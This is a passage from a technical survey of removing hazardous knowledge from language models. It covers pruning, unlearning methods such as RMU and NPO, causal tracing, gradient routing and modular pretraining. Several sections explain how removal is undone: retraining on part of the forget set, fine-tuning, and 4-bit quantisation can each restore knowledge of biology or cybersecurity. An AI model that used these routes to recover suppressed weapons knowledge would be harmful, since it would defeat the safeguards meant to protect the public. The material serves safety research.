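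The text used to choose what to prune can matter more than the kind of unit pruned. Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it on MBPP, a set of coding problems. The model solved 4.0% of them when text from eleven domains was used to choose which neurons to remove, and 66.8% when only the five domains that involve written answers were used. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) gained up to 15 points on the same model by choosing the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's output on the task, then adjusting the weights. An ability may seem to need most of a model only because the selection method is poor, so a failure to cut it out cleanly is weak evidence that it is entangled with other abilities.

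Removing one ability cleanly is also weak evidence that it was stored separately until someone has tried to restore it. Retraining on the wanted ability repairs the model but hides which components mattered, as it did for Python in Llama 3.2 1B. Jha found that a short fine-tune restored about half of the coding performance lost to heavy expert pruning. Retraining on the unwanted ability is a more informative test. Among experiments that tried to separate one ability from another, Michaud and colleagues' parity puzzles give the clearest result: only the networks retrained with the sparsity penalty reliably lost the unwanted skill. Those networks had a few dozen to a few hundred neurons and two families of skills, so the result is a reason to interpret the larger experiments cautiously, but it doesn't show how often a language model's abilities would return.

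## Unlearning experiments: whether knowing the location helps removal

Unlearning changes the values of weights through further training, which can in principle be more selective than deleting them. Most methods minimise a sum of two losses, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write as

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss penalises the model for any remaining knowledge of the forget set. The retain loss penalises it for getting worse on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two losses. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

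Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to make the forget text less probable. Without a retain loss, it severely damages the model. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels. Its score on questions about the novels fell from 59.4 to zero, but its score for knowledge of related fan-encyclopedia material, which it was supposed to keep, also fell from 66.9 to zero.

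### Scrambling the representation of hazardous text

The usual test for removing dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024. After unlearning, a model should score about 25%, the rate for guessing, and do as well as before on general exams such as MMLU. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that before unlearning, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B scores 76.3% in biology, 53.3% in chemistry and 47.7% in cybersecurity. A low score afterwards is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because models use partly different neurons for multiple-choice and written answers.

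Li, Pan and colleagues also proposed a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on the residual stream at one chosen layer. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its two losses as

forget loss = Σ ‖h(t) − c × u‖², summed over the tokens t of forget text

retain loss = Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖², summed over the tokens t of retain text

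Here h(t) is the model's current representation of a token, h₀(t) is the original model's representation of it, u is a random vector of length 1, and c is a constant. Suppose each representation has two numbers and c × u is (0, 5). A token of forget text at (3, 1) has a loss of 3² + 4², or 25, and training pushes it towards (0, 5). A token of retain text that drifts from (2, 2) to (2.1, 2) has a loss of 0.01. By the end of training, every token about a dangerous pathogen has much the same representation, and the later layers cannot compute an answer from it.

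RMU doesn't require knowing where the facts are stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that it updates only the MLP weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. Any hazardous knowledge in the other layers remains there, but the model no longer accesses it.

RMU's results vary widely between models. Atil and colleagues ran it on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and combined forgetting and general ability into one score, after correcting both for guessing. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B but by at most 0.01 for the Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. They attribute this partly to the fixed α, because the best value differed greatly between models.

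### Relearning as a test of removal

Relearning can show whether a low WMDP score reflects removal or only suppression, as it did for the model that seemed to have forgotten Korean. However, training on hazardous material also teaches that material, so a recovery might be new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by dividing the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. The experimenter makes the model unlearn both parts, retrains it on one, and tests it on the other. Any facts it recovers from the second part must have remained in the weights.

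Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, retraining on 80% of the forget set and testing on the remaining 20%. The table gives their results for cybersecurity, in percent. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of MLP blocks at right angles to their original values on forget text. CIR and MCU are additions meant to make unlearning last.

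| Method | MMLU after unlearning | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU removed 89% of the original model's above-chance score, but relearning restored it to 91% of its original value. In biology, the RMU model's score recovered from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% before unlearning. Some of the recovery may come from the model attempting such questions again, but that also counts as suppression, because the model could not have answered them without the facts.

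Xiao and colleagues explain the recovery by the directions that unlearning uses. They took the model's activations on forget text and found the directions along which these vary most. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along those few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Their approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses in one direction is

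share reversed = 1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If c × σ² × T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and relearning reverses only 3%. Many forget texts share the dominant directions, so retraining on some of the facts repairs access to all of them.

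MCU subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before it computes the forget loss, so that unlearning has to work through the minor ones. CIR, an earlier method, removes the dominant directions from the gradient instead. Adding MCU to RMU lowered the relearned score only from 54.6% to 53.9%, but combining it with CIR and MLP Breaking kept the relearned score at 31.6%. That left a fifth of the original margin above guessing, and MMLU fell by only 0.4 points. This is good evidence that unlearning after training can do much better than RMU, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since the formula predicts that longer retraining would recover more.

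### Where facts sit and where edits work

The methods above choose what to change by its effect on activations. A more direct plan is to find the weights that store the knowledge and change only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing for the finding and a method called ROME for the changing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then runs the noisy prompt again, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers restores the values from the clean run:

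tracing effect = (probability with restoration − noisy probability) / (clean probability − noisy probability)

If restoring one location raises the probability to 0.5, the effect there is 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. This suggests that much of the information about the fact passes through that location.

On average, early to middle MLP layers had the largest effects. ROME therefore edits one such layer, by default layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It adds a matrix v kᵀ to the layer's output weights, where k matches the model's internal representation of the subject and v pushes the output towards the new answer. The edit doesn't change the layer's output for inputs at right angles to k.

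Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, trying nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

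Tracing could hardly have predicted much about which edits would work, because edits worked almost everywhere. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override a fact that comes from another. Because an edit can succeed without changing the stored fact, its success doesn't confirm where the fact was, and the experiment doesn't refute causal tracing as an account of storage. Hase and colleagues also tried several other tasks, including erasing a fact. Tracing predicted success somewhat better in a task they had designed to resemble tracing, but even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

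In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of UNDO, tested whether knowing where a model stores knowledge helps remove it. They tried to make two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, forget 10% of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Three published methods for finding the relevant neurons gave a worse balance of forgetting and retention than picking 10% of the neurons at random.

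The published methods might have found the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right ones. They trained each model on the authors to be kept, then on the authors to be forgotten, and let the second round change only the output weights of a random 10% of the MLP neurons. They then ran unlearning twice from the resulting model, once on those neurons and once on a different 10%. They tried four unlearning methods, including RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. Knowing the location made no significant difference in any of 16 comparisons. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the balance score was 0.619 for the right neurons and 0.625 for the wrong ones.

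When unlearning changes only the wrong neurons, the right ones keep the values that training gave them, so whatever they stored is still there. Yet the model appears to have forgotten just as well as when the right ones are changed. The balance score measures output, since it depends on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest. The experiment therefore shows that changes almost anywhere can stop a model from producing knowledge, but not whether changing the right weights makes the forgetting last.

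In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps remove it. They suspected that causal tracing finds the components that turn a stored fact into an answer but misses the earlier ones that look it up. If so, editing the traced components would leave the fact in the residual stream, where other parts of the network could use it. Their experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and facts about which sports well-known athletes play. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where their accuracy rose fastest.

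They then taught each model a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components. Most methods worked on the original prompt, but only the lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful degree, producing the new answer over 40 points more often than the others. After edits based on tracing, the classifiers could still identify the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes restored up to 63% of the facts about the other half after edits based on tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

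The evidence for the relearning advantage comes from this task alone. In another sports task, all the forgotten athletes played the same sport, so retraining on half of them revealed the answer for the rest. With a more varied set of facts, retraining failed to recover the rest whichever components Guo and colleagues had edited. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so a recovery of 20% probably means that the model still favored many of the false answers. The edits may have durably replaced facts rather than erased them. The result is still compatible with those of Hase and Lee, since changes in many places can alter a model's output immediately, while changes where it retrieves a fact seem harder to get around or undo.

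### Personal data planted in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined a known location with a relearning test. They took 1,200 fictitious people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. For each group, they chose a random 5% of the individual weights in most of the network, with no overlap between groups. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Text about a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text changed all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

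The models did not memorise the details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, because 1% of the smaller model is roughly 10 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about 100,000 bits for each of a group's 200 people. Training apparently has to adjust many more weights than are strictly needed to store a fact.

Boglioni and colleagues compared four unlearning methods. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, can change any weight. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits early-to-middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. OracleGrad is given the list of planted weights and changes only those, using plain gradient ascent with a retain loss.

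To measure how precisely each method targeted the planted weights, they ranked all the weights by how much unlearning had changed them, or by how far it had reversed the change made during planting. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For each method, they reported whichever ranking gave the higher score. The table gives results for email addresses.

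| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation score, 1B model | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| Forget set: tokens still correct, 1B | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| Forget set: tokens still correct, 7B | 37.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Retain set: tokens still correct, 1B | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in MMLU, 7B (points) | +0.2 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |

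OracleGrad changes only the planted weights, so it would score 1.0 if it changed all of them and 0.915 if it left about 17% of them unchanged. SimNPO removed the target knowledge well while barely targeting the planted weights, as we would expect from Lee and colleagues' results, but it seriously damaged the larger model's general knowledge.

In the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on other personal data, then repeatedly asked them about the 100 people in the forget set. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, those with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. But SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, which nobody has explained. The larger model leaked much less in general, perhaps only because the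 test was too weak for it. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, so some entries may be hard to erase whatever the method.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. But their comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of targeting, because OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its loss and in how many weights it may change. It lacks a control in which OracleGrad changes a random set of weights of the same size. Lee and colleagues had a control of this kind and found no benefit from targeting, but they judged forgetting by outputs. An experiment with both the control and a relearning test would settle much of the dispute.

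LACUNA also does not show that natural knowledge is equally local. The experimenters chose where the personal data went and blocked it from going anywhere else, whereas in ordinary pretraining every passage can change every weight. The forget and retain sets also covered different kinds of detail, such as emails and phone numbers, because some methods did badly when both sets covered the same kind. Hazardous and harmless biology are unlikely to differ so neatly. Boglioni and colleagues themselves say that ordinary models may not store knowledge very locally.

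### Entanglement and collateral damage

Entanglement could prevent clean removal even when a developer knows where the knowledge is. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7% of the text, were the forget set, and most other subjects were the retain set. They held medicine, chemistry and earth science out of both sets to measure damage to subjects close to biology.

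They varied entanglement with selective gradient masking, a training method that steers chosen knowledge into chosen weights. They trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. To check the effect, they compared each model's final-layer representations of biology with those of other subjects. By three measures, the two sets were further apart in models with more masking, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

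Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from every model until the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which makes the right token about a third less likely on average. The damage to other subjects was smaller in the disentangled models with all three methods:

| Method | How it works | Damage in the most disentangled models |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently | About 4 times lower |
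| RMU | Scrambles representations of biology text | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | Trains on the retain set while pushing all weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower |

The result for WDR is uncertain because the models' error ranges overlap. With RMU, the model that had masking for 20% of training did about as well as the most disentangled ones, which breaks the pattern. RMU also did very little damage to the retain set in any model, so a fourfold reduction in that damage is small in absolute terms. In the neighbouring subjects, the same order held for WGA and WDR but was less clear for RMU.

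Entanglement probably causes some of the collateral damage, since neither the text nor the method can explain the difference. But masking also gathers biology into a few weights, so the disentangled models have more localised knowledge too, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary entanglement alone. Their experiment measures the collateral damage from a given amount of forgetting, but not whether the biology would return more slowly in a disentangled model.

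### How rounding can bring knowledge back

Quantising an unlearned model can restore the removed knowledge without any retraining. Suppose a weight is 0.237 and unlearning lowers it to 0.232. With 4-bit levels 0.1 apart, both values round to 0.2, so the quantised weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. With 8-bit levels 0.00625 apart, the original value rounds to 0.2375 and the new one to 0.23125, so the change survives.

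Zhang and colleagues discovered that 4-bit rounding can restore lost knowledge in models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning methods make only small changes to a model's weights, to protect the rest of what it knows. Common benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B. Among methods with a retain loss, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows how closely a model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

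| | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Model that never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The second row is a control. Rounding did not help a model that had never seen the novels, so the recovered text must have been in the unlearned models' weights. GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, gave similar results on the news articles.

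A tiny change to a weight can survive rounding if the weight lies near the boundary between two levels, because the change can push it across. If unlearning moves every weight by a fiftieth of the gap between levels, roughly one weight in fifty crosses a boundary and shifts by a whole level. The rounded model therefore keeps a coarse, noisy version of the unlearning, and how much forgetting survives may differ between methods and models.

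Results from Sadhu and colleagues do differ in this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the average weight change from existing methods was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit levels. Their method, MANSU, estimates which MLP layers contribute most to the model's answers on forget text and updates only the ten highest-ranked. Within those layers, it avoids the weights that matter most to the retain set. It then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. The table gives percentages for WMDP biology, and its last two rows come from versions of MANSU with a different choice of components.

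| | Full precision | 4-bit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| MANSU, random components | 50.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| MANSU, lowest-ranked components | 55.1 | 57.9 | 45.1 |

Sadhu and colleagues present recovery after quantisation as a systematic failure of earlier methods, but their figures are more mixed. With gradient ascent, the score recovered by 5 points, but the model was already at chance on MMLU. NPO did nearly as well as MANSU on all three measures, and its score fell further after quantisation. The largest recoveries were in Qwen3-8B on cybersecurity, where the score rose by 13.3 points after SimNPO. These recoveries are all far smaller than those on the Harry Potter novels. Exact recitation may be easier to restore than an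 exam score, or the methods may have changed the weights more in this study.

The last two rows are a more direct test of whether location matters, because they use the same method and differ only in which components it targets. Choosing components by their estimated contribution caused more forgetting than choosing them at random, and did much less damage to MMLU. This suggests that knowing the location helps, although the comparison depends on a single random draw. As further evidence of removal, Sadhu and colleagues measured how much the original components' contributions had changed after unlearning. A large change shows that the old route to the knowledge no longer works as before, but it doesn't rule out another route or show how quickly retraining would restore the old one.

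Larger weight changes can stop rounding from restoring unlearned material, but they can also damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and restricted unlearning to the modules with the largest gradients. With one version of gradient ascent, the match with the novels was about 16 both before and after 4-bit rounding. With another, the model's score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on TruthfulQA and to zero on TriviaQA.

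### What storage would have to be like

Unlearning after training could be reliable if the developer changed weights on every route to the knowledge. Existing methods for locating knowledge trace the route that the model uses during the test, so after a little retraining, the model might fall back on a second route that they missed, like those that Hochman and colleagues found. Missing a route would matter less if the developer disturbed the whole network and then repaired it, as UNDO does, but that takes much of the compute needed for pretraining.

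Lasting removal would also require that the weights storing the dangerous knowledge do little else. Changes have to be large to survive rounding and retraining, and large changes are safe only in weights that harmless knowledge doesn't need. In a heavily entangled model, a change too small to remove the dangerous knowledge permanently may still be large enough to damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

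Finally, the knowledge would have to be hard to rebuild from what remains. An email address is arbitrary, so a model that has lost it cannot work it out. A hazardous procedure may follow from chemistry or biology that the developer wants to keep, in which case a capable model could reconstruct it even after a perfect deletion.

LACUNA comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. It used arbitrary facts stored in weights that the experimenters had chosen, yet some of the facts still leaked. None of the experiments shows that ordinary pretraining stores hazardous knowledge so conveniently. A developer who controls pretraining can instead decide in advance which weights the hazardous text may change.

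## Training experiments: giving chosen knowledge its own removable weights

If training lets hazardous text change only certain weights, the developer can delete those weights afterward. Researchers judge this approach against the simpler one of leaving the text out of the training data.

### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. The stricter version of their filter deletes every document that contains at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version, which they used only in the final stage, passes those documents to a small classifier and keeps the ones it rates as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

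The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology and about as well on general knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, the models' scores on hazardous biology stayed comparatively low for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards fail within a few hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of hazardous text, much as RMU does.

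O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. But an attacker would also need good training data, and WMDP's questions and text collections cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering gives no protection against hazardous text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested filtered and unfiltered models with and without the abstracts. Both did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This fits the pruning experiments, where models lost stored facts before they lost the ability to use facts in the prompt. Circuit breaking did interfere with reading the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But fine-tuning a model and also giving it the text defeated every defence they tried.

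The tests measure facts more than competence. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The remaining questions still test what an expert would know, rather than whether a model can plan an experiment or work out why one failed. A model might lose many of the facts and still be useful for those tasks.

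Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because they come from a small set of documents, whereas writing something toxic takes no precise knowledge.

The main practical weakness is labelling. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), when the *Deep Ignorance* filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A stricter filter would discard more useful science, and a looser one would let more hazardous text in.

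### One biology article and one history article

Each step of ordinary training has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes a gradient for every weight. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed making the backward pass depend on the data. In its simplest form, the rule is

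new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 if this piece of text may change this weight and 0 if it may not. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method that Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement. The developer reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer as forget weights and calls the rest retain weights. Each piece of text then follows one of three rules:

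| Label | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All weights active | Forget weights only |
| Not biology | Forget weights switched off | Retain weights only |
| None | All weights active | All weights |

A toy model shows what the first two rules do. Its score for the right next word is r + f, where r comes from the retain weights and f from the forget weights. The target score is 1, the loss is ½(1 − r − f)², and the learning rate is 0.1. For both articles, r starts at 0.5 and f at 0.1.

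For a biology article, the forward pass uses both parts and gives 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. The backward pass gives r and f the same gradient, −0.4. SGTM discards the gradient for r, so r stays at 0.5 and only f changes, rising to 0.14.

For a history article, SGTM switches f off, so the score is 0.5, the shortfall is 0.5, and r rises to 0.55. Because f didn't contribute to the prediction, its gradient is zero and it stays at 0.1. Ordinary training would have raised r to 0.54 and f to 0.14 for either article.

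At the end of training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero. The model should still predict history text almost as well, because the retain weights have learned to do so on their own. It now has only the retain weights for predicting biology text.

The original version of gradient routing blocks the backward pass at chosen activations, which also changes the gradients of weights further back. This version still lets biology text change some of the weights that the developer keeps. SGTM computes every gradient as usual, then discards the unwanted ones. In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, a model trained with the original version ended with about the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had a fifth of the way through its training.

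### Why unlabelled text follows

The third rule lets an unlabelled biology article change any weight, but in practice much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the forget weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

This happens because the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is the neuron's activation multiplied by an error signal. Suppose training on labelled articles has already made a reserved neuron respond to viruses, so that its activation is 2 on an unlabelled article about flu, while an ordinary neuron's is 0.5. If both receive the same error signal, the reserved neuron's weight gets four times the update. The reserved neuron also improves the prediction, which shrinks the error and leaves less for the other neurons to learn.

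Cloud and colleagues saw this in a model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let training change only the weights that feed one dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted training on those words. They found no such effect with DEMix, an older design in which each text passes through only one of several separate modules. In DEMix, the module for the unwanted subject is inactive while the model learns from unlabelled text, so it cannot learn anything from that text.

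Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the forget weights. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They define

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, a model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens during training. After its removable weights were deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second number as a share of the first, here 0.7%. For a model trained on filtered data, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

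Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. These results are encouraging, but they cover a narrow range of model sizes and an easy task. Spanish has its own vocabulary, while biology shares most of its words with medicine and chemistry, so the percentages may not hold for a scientific subject.

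### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, similar to the models in Wybitul and colleagues' entanglement experiment. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They took the labels from Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier, which leaves plenty of biology in articles with other labels. They marked a random 10% of the remaining text as not biology and left the other 90% unlabelled, so most history articles, for example, could change any weight.

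The table compares SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removes biology articles, and the strict filter also removes articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Each method's compute penalty is the share of training that an ordinary model could skip and still match that method's loss. The aim is a high penalty for biology and a low one for all other subjects.

| | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
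|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

The filters have negative penalties in the last row because their models trained on other subjects in the time saved on biology. SGTM's penalty of about 6% on general knowledge is modest, though 6% of the cost of a large training run is a lot of money.

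The damage to neighbouring subjects is a more serious problem. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the weak filter but set the model back about five times as far in medicine, chemistry and earth science. Shilov and colleagues stress that SGTM gives a higher biology loss at any given loss on the other subjects. That is a fair comparison of methods, but a developer choosing among the finished models might well prefer the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues suspect that filtering looks good here partly because the model is small. A larger model learns more from each example, so the few hazardous documents that escape a filter could matter more.

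The relearning test gives better evidence that the knowledge was gone. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all the data. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology, about a tenth of the roughly 137 million in the original training data. The weak-filter model needed 85 million, and the strict-filter and SGTM models each needed 92 million, about two-thirds of the original amount. When the SGTM and weak-filter models started with the same general ability, the SGTM model recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

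However, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, when its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. The reserved heads and neurons contain about 4.2 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about a megabyte, probably far too little for the subject. Much of the apparent removal was therefore a failure to learn. In a looser version, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text change some shared weights. The penalty was then 30% before deletion and 88% after it. This version better demonstrates that a model can gather knowledge in one place and then lose it, but the removal is less complete.

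The results are also all measured as loss, because a model this small cannot answer WMDP questions well enough to test. A high loss could come from a few biological terms that the model gives extremely low probabilities, but Shilov and colleagues corrected for this and found that errors had risen across many words.

### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules beside the ordinary MLP block in each layer, one per subject. The output of the layer is

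output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A hospital's version of the model could have the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off, for example.

The models had 800 million weights and were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always changes the module, and half the time it changes the core too. A batch of general text always changes the core. One time in five, a random module is also switched on and trained, so that the core works with or without the modules.

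With the virology module off, the model was about as weak in virology as a model trained without virology text, even though half of the virology batches had changed the core. Presumably the module had absorbed most of the subject. The model performed about as well as the filtered models on general text and on the subjects whose modules were on. Several modules also worked together, although training had never switched on more than one for labelled text. Four modules therefore give 16 possible versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each version.

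The saving matters only to a developer who wants several versions. One who wants to release a single model without virology can filter the data and train once. Training on filtered data and then adding a small adapter for each subject also takes less compute than GRAM. This method did about as well as GRAM in the main test, but it generally got worse when more than one adapter was on.

GRAM's clearest advantage came when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. To measure how much knowledge remained after removal, they found the point in an ordinary model's training at which it had the same loss on the removed subjects. That point was 85% of the way through training for both filtering and adapters, and 60% for GRAM. Filtering and adapters treat unlabelled virology as general text, so the whole model learns it, while GRAM stores some of it in the virology module. Even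 60% is far from complete removal, though part of it reflects grammar and general vocabulary, which help a model predict text on any subject.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, the largest test of gradient routing among these studies. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at almost every size, and with both methods larger models fell relatively further behind on the removed subjects. One explanation is that small models mostly learn general language, which survives the removal, while large ones learn more subject-specific knowledge. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion weights GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, did not fit the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their training settings.

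Their relearning test is much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens per subject compared with 305 million. They also kept that amount fixed while the models and their training data grew, so the attack became relatively weaker, which explains some of the apparent gain in resistance.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to do the same for models that already exist. (They are not the group that compared fact recall with in-context learning in pruned models.) Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models and has four stages:

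1. Count how often the model uses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference and add the copies as new "target" experts. Weaken the originals by scaling them to between 30% and 70% of their strength.
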